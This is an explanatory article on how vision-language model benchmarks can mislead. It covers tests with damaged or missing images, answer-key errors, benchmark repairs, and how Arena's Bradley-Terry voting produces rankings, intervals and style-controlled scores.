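|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94–98% | 77–90% | 79–92% |
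| Top half black | 85–89% | 69–79% | 71–86% |
| Three quarters black | 76–81% | 64–72% | 66–81% |
| Half noise | 78–93% | 69–78% | 74–85% |
| Three quarters noise | 54–75% | 64–73% | 71–81% |
| Entirely black | 50–57% | 38–51% | 50–56% |

When given an entirely black picture, the models did little better than random guessing on POPE and MME, so they clearly use the images on those tests. On A-OKVQA, where random guessing gives 25%, they still scored 38–51% with the black picture.

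Lan and colleagues consider the drops in accuracy in the middle rows small given how badly the images were damaged, but the drops look larger after allowing for guessing. With three quarters of the image black, average accuracy on POPE fell from 96% to 78%, so the models lost nearly 40% of their margin over the 50% expected from guessing.

POPE accuracy also understates how much a model misses, because half the correct answers are "no" and a model that sees nothing can score 50% by always answering "no". In a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 77% when three quarters of the image was black. It still answered correctly for 96% of the absent objects, but it found only 58% of those present, down from 95%.

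Damaging the images also changed the models' ranking. Gemma was joint last on the original POPE images, first with the top half black, and last by 11 points with half noise. Most of these gaps are a few points on 300 questions and could be chance, but Gemma's fall from 94% to 78% under noise is too large to be chance. A firm with grainy photographs could not have predicted that fall from the original scores.

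Next, Lan and colleagues took images where the right answer was "yes" and removed only the object in the question. Blacking out the object's exact shape lowered the share of "yes" answers on POPE from 93–99% to 67–94%. A person might also recognise a baseball glove from the silhouette this leaves. When a black rectangle over the whole area hid the outline too, the models still answered "yes" in 44–84% of cases.

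In 117 images, an image-editing model replaced the object with something else, so the correct answer was always "no". The six models tested still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time.

But their answers were less certain after the swap. Lan and colleagues found that the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" averaged 4.56 for the original images (odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes") and 1.05 after the swap (about 3 to 1). Accuracy scores don't show this drop because both answers are counted as "yes".

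Few models used the "unknown" option when they had it. When three quarters of the image was black, none chose it more than 9% of the time. When three quarters was noise, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma chose it for about 80% of questions, but four of the other five chose it for 3% or fewer. The stability extended beyond closed questions to AMBER, where models describe images freely. With the image intact, 7% of the objects Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned had no support in it. That share rose to 12% when the top half was black and 77% when the whole image was black.

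Lan and colleagues offer three explanations. The image representation may be redundant, so the remaining tokens carry the same information. The questions may need only coarse information, such as the type of scene. Or the wording of the questions may suggest the answer. The results with black pictures largely rule out wording as the main explanation on POPE, but wording clearly helps on A-OKVQA. The results with swapped objects suggest that models rely on coarse scene information. The experiments cannot fully separate this explanation from redundancy, because a half-black photograph still has plenty of both coarse information and redundancy.

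### Why losing detail can be harmless

Much of this is arguably how good vision should work. Photographs contain far more detail than most questions require, and a person can recognise a dog on a beach from a thumbnail. A model that failed whenever part of an image was missing would be of little use for phone photographs taken in poor light. Lan and colleagues themselves name answering correctly from weakened images as a goal for future models.

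In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on when this reply holds. They shrank images before giving them to Qwen2-VL-7B. Halving the width and height removes 75% of the image tokens, and cutting both to a third removes 89%.

| Test | Full size | Half width and height | One third |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (objects present or absent) | 88.4 | 86.2 | 82.9 |
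| MMBench, English (general abilities) | 78.9 | 75.0 | 69.0 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 80.7 | 64.9 | 48.8 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 81.6 | 65.0 | 24.8 |

Most image detail is redundant for recognising everyday objects, and coping without it is a strength, but the detail isn't redundant for reading text and charts. The reply is therefore a good defence of the models but a weaker defence of using POPE or MMBench to choose one for invoices, since a model could do well on both and still misread small print. It also doesn't justify the "yes" answers after a swap, when the image still had its detail and the correct answer had changed.

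### Markers that change the ranking

Models can also react to details that should not matter. Some questions in BLINK, a test of visual perception, refer to markers drawn on the image, as in the depth task, where the model must pick which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on BLINK and on larger sets of similar questions, using 16 styles that varied the markers' colour, shape and size and the style and position of their labels. Changing the style moved a model's accuracy by up to 21%.

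In the paper's detailed results, a larger label put InternVL3-8B, a small downloadable model, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the depth task. The introduction claims that replacing circles with squares did this, but the detailed results show the opposite for squares.

| Marker | InternVL3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Default red circle | 76.5%, joint 4th | 77.6%, joint 2nd |
| Square | 63.5%, 8th | 84.7%, 2nd |
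| Larger label | 77.6%, joint 3rd | 76.5%, 5th |

These percentages are based on 85 questions, so InternVL3's lead with the larger label is a single question, which is little evidence of which model is better. The square had a much bigger effect, as InternVL3 answered 11 fewer questions correctly and Gemini answered six more.

If squares had lowered every model's score equally, the order would have stayed the same. A ranking changes when a design choice affects two models differently and the difference is larger than the gap between their scores. Feng and colleagues found no style that was best or worst for every model. In a bootstrap comparison, every model had at least one style that made a statistically significant difference.

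Even the compression used to store the images changed the models' ranking on the depth task, at quality settings where people can hardly see a difference. On MME, which has no markers, the same settings produced only one change in rank. The findings are therefore weak evidence about tests in which nothing is drawn on the image. They matter more to a firm that plans to circle a suspected defect and ask a model about it. Such a firm should test the candidate models with the marker it will use.

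### Wrong answers in the answer key

Benchmark answers are sometimes wrong. POPE takes its answers from labels that people added to an older photograph collection, and Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck all 500 images. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. In one image, for example, the "motorcycle" was a scooter. Of the "no" answers, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

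The errors were mostly in one direction, which favoured models that readily answer "yes". POPE's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of the objects present that it reports). With the original answers, InternVL2.5-26B came first of 17 models with 90.1%, and InternVL2.5-78B came 12th with 88.7%. The 26B model answered "yes" to 54% of questions and the 78B model to 44%. After the corrections, the 78B model rose to second with 94.1% and the 26B model fell to tenth with 91.3%, because the original answer key had counted many of the 78B model's correct "no" answers as wrong.

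The rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same, so the corrections mainly changed how the two balance in F1. The original top 12 models also spanned only 1.4 points, so small corrections could reorder them.

Newer tests have bad questions too. Joshi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to inspect the questions that all 27 of their models got wrong, and discarded any it flagged as mislabelled, ambiguous or too blurred to answer. This removed 42% of their spatial questions and 24% of MMMU-Pro. They chose to risk discarding good questions rather than keep bad ones, so the true share of bad questions may be lower.

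### Repairs, and whether they change rankings

The most direct way to repair a test is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues tested three models without the images and removed every question that at least one of them got right. About a quarter of each test remained. The table shows accuracy before and after the removal.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
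|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

Second and third place swapped on two of the three tests, but first place never changed. The swaps are weak evidence of a real difference. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428.

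This method also deletes many good questions. If M models guess at random among N options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M. With three models and four options that is 58%, so luck alone would remove more than half of a flawless test. More options reduce the problem. One version of MMMU-Pro has up to ten, which would lower the figure to about 27%. To allow for lucky guesses, Joshi and colleagues removed a multiple-choice question only if more than one of their 27 models answered it correctly blind. For most open-ended questions, one correct blind answer was enough.

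Joshi and colleagues removed 72% of the questions in their general category, which includes MMBench and MMMU-Pro, because models could answer them without the image. After the full set of repairs, which included a final selection of questions that separate strong models from weak ones, the range of scores widened from 65–80% to 10–65%. The order of the models stayed largely the same, but this doesn't show that the order of five leading models would too. The tested models ranged from about 1 billion to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Joshi and colleagues note that even uninformative questions can recover the order when gaps in ability are that large.

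Blind tests also miss patterns that a model has not yet learned. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a check for test designers. They train a text-only model on four fifths of a test's questions and answers, score it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every question has been scored. On VSI-Bench this raised the blind score from 25% to 43%. On MMMU it made almost no difference, which suggests that models answer MMMU blind from general knowledge.

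They then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to predict from such patterns. For a model trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without vision widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the wider gap came from which questions were removed. But the cuts took out 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the shorter test measures a different mix of skills.

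Singla and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate new questions from the image alone. Gemini had led on the original questions with 74.3%, ahead of Qwen3.5-9B with 69.3%. On the new ones Qwen led with 42.0% and Gemini came third with 35.9%. The change of leader may simply reflect a different set of questions, rather than Qwen being better at seeing and Gemini at guessing. The new questions were harder, and human reviewers had to correct 43% of the generated answers. The small models in the study, including Qwen, had also scored only 5–9% on the original questions without images, so guessing explains little of their original scores.

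The last repair is to keep the questions and add controls. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test, includes one run without the images and another with the images but without the questions. Ahmed and colleagues pair each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. A good model should notice the problem in the last three cases, but the ten models they tested answered as if they had the right evidence in 45–88% of them. A firm that used such a model to read invoices could get a total for a page that failed to upload.

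Training on such examples reduced the rate to 3–18%, but it also made the models refuse some questions about valid images. One model refused between 3.5% and 25% of these questions across four training runs. A firm might accept these refusals if its staff can handle them. A leaderboard that counts every refusal as a wrong answer, as OpenCompass does on MMStar, would lower the model's score for them and give it no credit for declining to read a blank page.

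## How votes between anonymous models become a ranking

Unlike a fixed test, an arena ranks models using only users' votes, and each vote compares two models on one request. To rank about a hundred models, Arena has to combine votes on thousands of pairs. Some pairs have probably never been compared, because one model was removed from the site before the other was added.

### One battle, from upload to vote

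Suppose a user uploads a photo of a restaurant receipt and asks for the total. Because the first message contains an image, the site selects two vision-language models. In the system *VisionArena* documents, a first message without an image would go to two text models.

The user sees two answers without the models' names. One might read "€47.50", and the other might give the same figure with a list of the dishes. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the user can vote at once or keep chatting with the same two models. After the vote, the site reveals both names and draws new models for the next message. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. Votes also don't count when users choose the two models themselves.

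Since May 2026 the ranking has included votes from a second kind of battle. Arena turns 10% of its direct chats, in which a user normally talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models. These battles follow an earlier conversation and tend to involve longer and harder requests. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

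Arena also discards some votes before it calculates the ranking. It removes most copies of very common prompts, votes from users whose voting looks arbitrary, and conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking its name. In September 2025 it began removing image-generation requests from the Vision data, because the models on that board could only reply in text.

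### Which models meet, and what a tie is worth

According to Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every public model typically has the same chance of selection, with some adjustments. At least 20% of battles are between two public models. The rest can include an unreleased model under a code name, which lets its developer test it privately.

A model should have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. Two models in the Arena table of 13 March 2026 had 809 and 847, possibly because Arena had removed some of their votes since listing them. Vote counts varied widely even near the top, where the third-placed model had 2,922 and the ninth had 81,858.

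Arena has corrected for this since July 2025 by giving less weight to battles between models that meet often. If one pair has met 1,000 times and another 100 times, each battle of the second pair counts ten times as much. The correction makes the scores less certain, because a few votes can have large weights. When Arena introduced the correction, it warned of wider intervals and more ties in rank, especially on the Vision board, which had fewer votes per model.

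If the user declares a tie, the ranking counts half a win and half a loss for each model. If model A wins 50 battles against model B, loses 30 and ties 20, it scores 60 out of 100, or 60%. If Arena ignored ties, A would score 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, so counting ties brings the two models' scores closer together.

Ties are common enough to matter. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early arena for images that offered more than 20 models, let users give reasons for their votes and updated its leaderboard every few hours. Of the 8,076 votes it collected in 102 days, 12% were ties and another 16% rejected both answers as bad.

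The code that Arena published for its early rankings also counts "both bad" as a tie, so two wrong readings of the receipt have the same effect as two right ones. An arena score measures how a model compares with others, not how often its answers are correct, so scores would not change if every model misread the small print equally often.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question whether arenas should treat ties like draws in chess. A chess draw suggests that the players are about equally strong, but a tie between models may only mean that the request was easy. For example, a weak model and a strong one can both read a clearly printed receipt.

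### From votes to strengths

The simplest way to rank the models would be by their share of wins, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then rank too high. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by estimating all the strengths together. If a and b are the strengths of models A and B, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to every strength changes nothing.

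Arena estimates the strengths with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. *VisionArena* describes the setup, in which each battle becomes one row of data, with 1 in the column for the model shown first, −1 in the column for the model shown second and 0 in the columns for all other models. The outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The regression then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Arena can add columns for other influences, such as answer length, which is how style control works.

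The Bradley-Terry model also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time. These odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or in about 69 of 100 battles.

The arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Recent games count for more in Elo, which suits chess players, whose strength changes, but it also means that the same votes in a different order give different ratings. A released model usually stays the same, so LMSYS, the research group then running the arena, switched to Bradley-Terry, as its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) confirms that the current code still uses Bradley-Terry, although the scores look like Elo ratings.

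### What 400 points means

The raw strengths are small numbers such as 0.4, so Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000. It may also shift all the scores by the same amount to hold one reference model at a fixed value. These adjustments don't change the order of the models, but a reader needs to know which formula applies to turn a gap in scores into a chance of winning, and Arena's publications give different formulas.

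Chou and colleagues print a version with base e in the post that launched the image leaderboard. Under that version, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The usual Elo scale has base 10, which makes the same lead worth odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Arena's code uses base 10. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reprints the calculation from the arena's notebook, which sets the base to 10 and puts the natural logarithm of 10 in each row where the description above has 1. The strengths therefore come out as powers of ten before the code multiplies them by 400. Arena's 2023 launch post also gives base 10. In a discussion titled *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, a user asked about small differences between the notebook and the public table, and the arena's team replied that the published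 scores came from a script with the same settings.

The confusion may come from leaving out that logarithm. In a later post on an extended version of its method, Arena writes the model with base e and then says it multiplies the results by 400 and adds 1,000. Following those two steps literally gives the formula that Chou and colleagues printed.

The March 2026 table can be used to check which base the scores use without relying on old code. After n battles against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the 95% margin of error for a model's strength is about 3.9/√n on the base-e scale. The 17th-place model had 1,446 votes, which gives a margin of 0.103, or 18 points if the scores use base 10 and 41 points if they use base e. Arena printed a margin of 16. Ties reduce the margin somewhat, which can explain the difference between 18 and 16, but about 85% of the votes would have to be ties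 to reduce 41 to 16. The current table therefore also uses base 10.

The table below applies both formulas to the model in first place, which scored 1288. A tie counts as half a win.

| Opponent's rank | Opponent's score | Gap | Wins per 100 battles (base 10) | With base e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1279 | 9 | 51 | 51 |
| 5th | 1261 | 27 | 54 | 52 |
| 20th | 1223 | 65 | 59 | 54 |
| 50th | 1158 | 130 | 68 | 58 |
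| 102nd | 883 | 405 | 91 | 73 |

The choice of base hardly matters among the leaders but matters a lot for large gaps.

### What a buyer misses by reading only ranks

The fifth-placed model should win about 46 of 100 battles against the leader, counting each tie as half a win. If 20 of the 100 were ties, the leader would win 44 and lose 36. The fifth-placed model cost a quarter as much, so a buyer who picked the leader by rank alone would pay four times as much for answers that voters prefer only slightly more often.

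The gap in score between neighboring ranks can also vary widely. The last two models in the table were 38 points apart, while first and fifth place were 27 points apart. The models in 13th and 14th place both scored 1239. A buyer should therefore look at the scores first and use the ranks only to find models in the table.

The scores are uncertain too. First place had 1288 ± 8, second 1279 ± 10 and fifth 1261 ± 9. If the errors in these scores are independent, first place leads fifth by 27 ± 12 points and should win between 52 and 56 of 100 battles against it. First place leads second by 9 ± 13 points, so the second-place model could be stronger.

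### Intervals and rank spread

These margins originally came from the bootstrap, resampling votes instead of test questions. *VisionArena* resampled the battles 100 times. In July 2025, LMArena replaced this method with a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. It has since published the code as a package, Arena-Rank, which anyone can run on the votes LMArena releases.

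Arena uses the intervals to calculate each model's rank spread. It defines a model's best possible rank as one more than the number of other models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst as one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

The fifth-placed model's interval runs from 1252 to 1270. Only the leader's interval, from 1280 to 1296, lies entirely above that. The second-placed model's interval starts at 1269, so the two overlap. The fifth-placed model's best possible rank is therefore 2, and Arena lists its worst as 10.

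Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but that rule is a poor way to compare two particular models. The first-place model's spread is 1 to 4 and the fifth-place model's is 2 to 10, so they count as tied even though their score intervals do not overlap. The leader's spread extends to 4 only because the second, third and fourth models might be better. A buyer choosing between the first and fifth models should compare their scores and intervals directly.

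Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good. The fourth-placed model scored 1274 ± 8, and its interval overlaps the leader's by two points. But if the errors are independent, the gap between the two scores is 14 ± 11 points, which favours the leader.

More votes narrow a model's interval but may not settle its rank. The model in ninth place had 81,858 votes and a margin of only 6 points, yet its rank spread was 5 to 16 because so many models had similar scores. The model in 17th place had 1,446 votes and a rank spread of 6 to 28.

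### Whether one number can describe a model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single strength for all requests, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Such cycles can arise if models are good at different things. In the invented example below, the three kinds of request are equally common, and voters always agree on the order.

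| Request | Best answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a receipt | A | B | C |
| Describe a photograph | B | C | A |
| Explain a meme | C | A | B |

Three hypothetical models, A, B and C, compete on three equally common types of image, including receipts and memes. A beats B on receipts and memes, so it wins two thirds of their battles. B also wins two thirds of its battles against C, and C wins two thirds against A. If all the pairs meet equally often, the three models get the same score, and the ranking predicts that any two of them will each win half their battles. The ranking wouldn't help a firm that processes receipts choose between them, although A is always the best model for that job.

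*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked for contradictions of this kind in Chatbot Arena's votes. It took sets of three models in which the first won most of its battles against the second, and the second won most of its battles against the third. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of the sets, and Elo did so in 68%. Not all of the remaining 23% are circles, since some pairs may have had only a few battles, and a majority of a few votes can easily be due to chance.

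In WildVision's table, GPT-4o was first with 1235 points and GPT-4V was second with 1132. A gap of 103 points implies that GPT-4o should win about 64% of their battles, but Lu and colleagues report that it won 77%. GPT-4o had fought only 434 battles in total, so the difference could be partly chance.

A much larger study points in the same direction. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Arena votes to test how well the scores predict battles between related models. Votes were 1.37 times as decisive as predicted between versions of the same model, 1.26 times between different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times between models from the same developer. Their explanation is that when two answers are nearly the same, the voter decides on the few details that differ, and the newer version may be better on most of those.

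The effect is small when the scores are close. If the factor of 1.37 applies to the logarithm of the odds, a predicted win rate of 54% becomes about 55%. Bakshi and colleagues also found that correcting for the effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. Assuming that each model has a single strength therefore seems good enough for ranking models by overall popularity. It is less reliable for predicting a contest between two models, such as an old version and its replacement, so a buyer considering that upgrade should compare the two directly.

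### Opponents, versions and voters

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, which opponents a model met would affect only the precision of its score, but when preferences form a circle, it also affects the score itself. Suppose A and B from the example had met nine times as often as either had met C. Without weights, the calculation would put A about 100 points above B, with C halfway between them. Arena's weights would bring all three back to the same score.

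Weighting cannot help if two models have never met. If C had left the site before A arrived, the calculation would have only A's wins over B and B's wins over C. It would predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when A would actually win only a third of their battles. The example is extreme, but it shows an exception to Arena's statement that weighting keeps the scores unbiased however it samples the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena has made its rankings less reliable by retiring models, often without announcement.

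The calculation also assumes that a model stays the same. LMSYS originally combined the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them in 2023, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a larger gap than that between first and fifth place on the 2026 Vision board. LMSYS could not tell at first whether users preferred the older version or whether the mix of voters and opponents had changed, so it put the older version back on the site to collect new votes. A developer can change a model without changing its name, so a buyer should check that the version on offer is the one in the table.

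Another assumption is that the votes are independent. The battles in the VisionArena dataset came from 14,031 users, about two battles each on average, but some people may have voted far more often. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's public data do not identify the voters. If a few people cast many of the votes, an interval that assumes independence understates the uncertainty.

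There is some evidence that individual votes are reasonable. For *VisionArena*, doctoral students served as experts and judged a sample of battles without relying on the users' votes. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the users 72% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (77%). With ties included, the figures fell to 56% and 59%, so people often disagree about whether either answer is better.

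### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes someone would have to remove to put a different model first. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores in full. The recalculation confirms every change they report, although a smaller set of votes might sometimes be enough.

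| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (text) | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because they are very unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model, and fitting the model lowers the favourite's score to make them more probable. Removing the two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first.

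The result for Vision Arena is less alarming than 0.094% sounds. In the scores that *VisionArena* published from about 30,000 battles, Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp ranked first with 1210 points and GPT-4o second with 1202. An 8-point lead means winning about 51 of 100 battles, so a small change should be enough to reverse it. The 17 models each took part in about 3,500 battles on average, and 28 votes are nearly 1% of that. Someone would also have to choose those votes deliberately, since removing 28 at random would hardly affect the scores.

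Basketball rankings were more sensitive than Vision Arena by this measure, so the problem is not specific to votes on AI models. It occurs when the best competitors are close together. MT-bench was much more stable, and Huang and colleagues think its carefully designed questions and expert judges may be the reason. It also included only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead.

Readers can identify most close contests from rank spreads and intervals, but not all. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on bootstrap intervals, and found that in some arenas the only model in first place lost that position after they removed a small share of the votes. The intervals show how much the scores would vary with another random sample of votes, but not how far the result depends on a few unusual votes in the sample Arena has.

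## What arena users ask and what they reward

An Arena score depends on what users ask and which answers they prefer. *VisionArena* is still a useful record of both, although its conversations date from February to September 2024 and its models are now old. The site was free and required no registration, so nobody knows exactly who its users were. *VisionArena* infers from their languages and questions that most lived in North America, Europe or East Asia and worked in science or engineering. English accounted for 62% of the battles, Russian for 11%, Chinese for 8% and Vietnamese for 5%.

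### What people ask about images

The dataset consists of the 30,000 battles plus direct chats with a single model. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, sorted the prompts into eight categories. A prompt can belong to several categories, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Direct chats | Battles |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in the image | 70% | 61% |
| Diagrams | 31% | 24% |
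| Homework or exam questions | 31% | 18% |
| Coding | 12% | 10% |
| Captioning (a general description of the image) | 11% | 17% |
| Humour | 6% | 12% |
| Creative writing | 5% | 7% |
| Identifying objects, places or people | 3% | 6% |

The category in the first row covers any request that requires reading text in the image, including explaining a captioned meme or solving a photographed algebra problem, so it is less relevant to a firm with invoices to read than it may look. In the battles, 66% of the humour prompts and 86% of the homework prompts also fell into this category. Users did bring some office work. Extracting handwritten text was among the 20 largest topics in the direct chats, though no single topic made up more than 6% of those chats.

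The format also differed from a typical business task. A conversation could include only one image, and 86% of the battles ended after a single exchange, so the votes provide almost no evidence of how well models handle invoices photographed over several pages. *VisionArena* lists medicine, geospatial work and visual assistance, such as describing scenes to blind people, as underrepresented.

Direct chats contained more homework and diagrams than battles, which contained more captioning, humour and creative writing. *VisionArena* suggests that people used direct chat to get free help from commercial models with daily tasks. If so, direct chats are better evidence of what people need from a model, but the ranking used only votes from battles. In May 2026, Arena decided to count votes from battles that interrupt direct chats, which should make the battles behind the ranking more like direct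 chats.

Shares like these also depend on the model that labels the prompts. When Arena (2025) changed its labelling model, the share of prompts labelled as instruction following dropped, and Arena attributes most of the change to the new labeller. A change in the published shares is therefore weak evidence that users have started asking for different things.

### Ranks by category and language

Arena ranks models separately in each category. According to LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*, each category's ranking uses the same method as the overall one but includes only the conversations in that category. *VisionArena* ranked 17 models this way, and the table gives the ranks of six of them.

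| Model | Overall | Captioning | Text reading | Homework | Diagrams | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| InternVL2-26B | 9 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Reka Flash | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 10 |

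The top three models overall stayed in the top four in every category and language, so a buyer who could afford any of them had little to lose by using the overall table. Further down, the choice of category mattered more. InternVL2, a downloadable model from the Chinese group OpenGVLab, was ninth overall, fourth in Chinese and 14th in Russian. Its overall rank would have led a Chinese firm to underrate it and a Russian firm to overrate it.

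The category ranks are based on far fewer votes. InternVL2 took part in 1,683 battles. If Chinese made up the same share of those as of the whole dataset, the model's fourth place in Chinese came from about 130 battles, which gives a margin of error of roughly 60 points either way. In the overall table, 63 points separated 10th place from 14th. InternVL2 was probably better in Chinese than in Russian, since a difference of ten places is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact rank in either language is unreliable.

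The same problem affects Arena's current Vision table, dated 13 March 2026, where the leader's score had a margin of error of 8 points. If captioning still accounts for 17% of votes, the leader's margin of error in that category would be about 19 points, more than the 14 points between first and fourth place overall. A category board gives a buyer more relevant votes but fewer of them, so its ranking is less certain.

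On 3 March 2026, Arena opened its Document board, which ranks models on PDF files that users upload. This board is closer to invoice work than the text-reading category, which includes memes and homework.

### How style control works

Voters may prefer an answer because it is right, or because it is long and neatly laid out. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to separate these influences in the text arena, and *VisionArena* applied the same method to images. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces the scores. With a term for length alone, the formula is

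P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g·z))

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is, g is the effect of length on votes, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. The regression estimates g and the strengths together from all the battles. The strengths then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length. LMSYS also includes terms for the number of headers, lists and bold passages.

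To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore gives 20/60, or 0.33, when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 20/1,020, or 0.02, when they are 520 and 500. This makes sense because a reader would notice the first difference but probably not the second. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that the effects of length, headers and the rest are comparable.

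In the text arena, the effect of length was 0.249, and the effects of lists, headers and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a term for length, the estimated effect of lists included part of the effect of length.

*VisionArena* estimated the effect of length separately for each category. The table shows these estimates alongside the share of battles in which the voter rated both answers bad.

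| Category | Effect of length | Both answers bad |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 0.46 | 11% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 14% |
| Humour | 0.30 | 18% |
| Reading text | 0.25 | 21% |
| Identifying objects, places or people | 0.17 | 22% |
| Diagrams | 0.20 | 26% |
| Coding | 0.20 | 29% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 31% |

Length mattered most in the categories where voters least often rejected both answers. For captioning, *VisionArena* plausibly suggests that most models could already identify the main subject of a picture, so voters chose between two acceptable descriptions on style. On a homework problem, one answer was more likely to be plainly wrong, so voters could also judge correctness.

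These effects are large enough to change ranks. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual after rescaling, a model whose answers were typically one unit longer than an equally good rival's would win 61% of captioning battles and 55% of homework battles. On the Arena scale, that would be a lead of about 80 points for captioning and 33 for homework.

*VisionArena* also measured how specific each answer was by counting the named people, places and things in it. Answers with more names did better, especially when the user wanted something identified (an effect of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for captioning). The count includes wrong names, so naming the wrong building raises it as much as naming the right one.

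### What the adjustment changed

Controlling for answer length and formatting moved InternVL2 from 9th to 11th overall and from 7th to 10th on captioning. Reka Flash fell from 11th to 14th overall. Claude 3 Haiku, whose answers averaged 342 tokens to InternVL2's 439, rose from 12th to 10th. GPT-4o took first place from Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp, which had been 8 points ahead.

InternVL2 was still the highest-rated open model after the ranks were adjusted for style, two places ahead of MiniCPM, the next open model. The adjusted ranks therefore do not support *VisionArena*'s claim that InternVL2 held this position largely because of its style. In Chinese it fell only from fourth to fifth, so style explains little of its strength there. The results do support the narrower claim that long answers had raised its rank on captioning.

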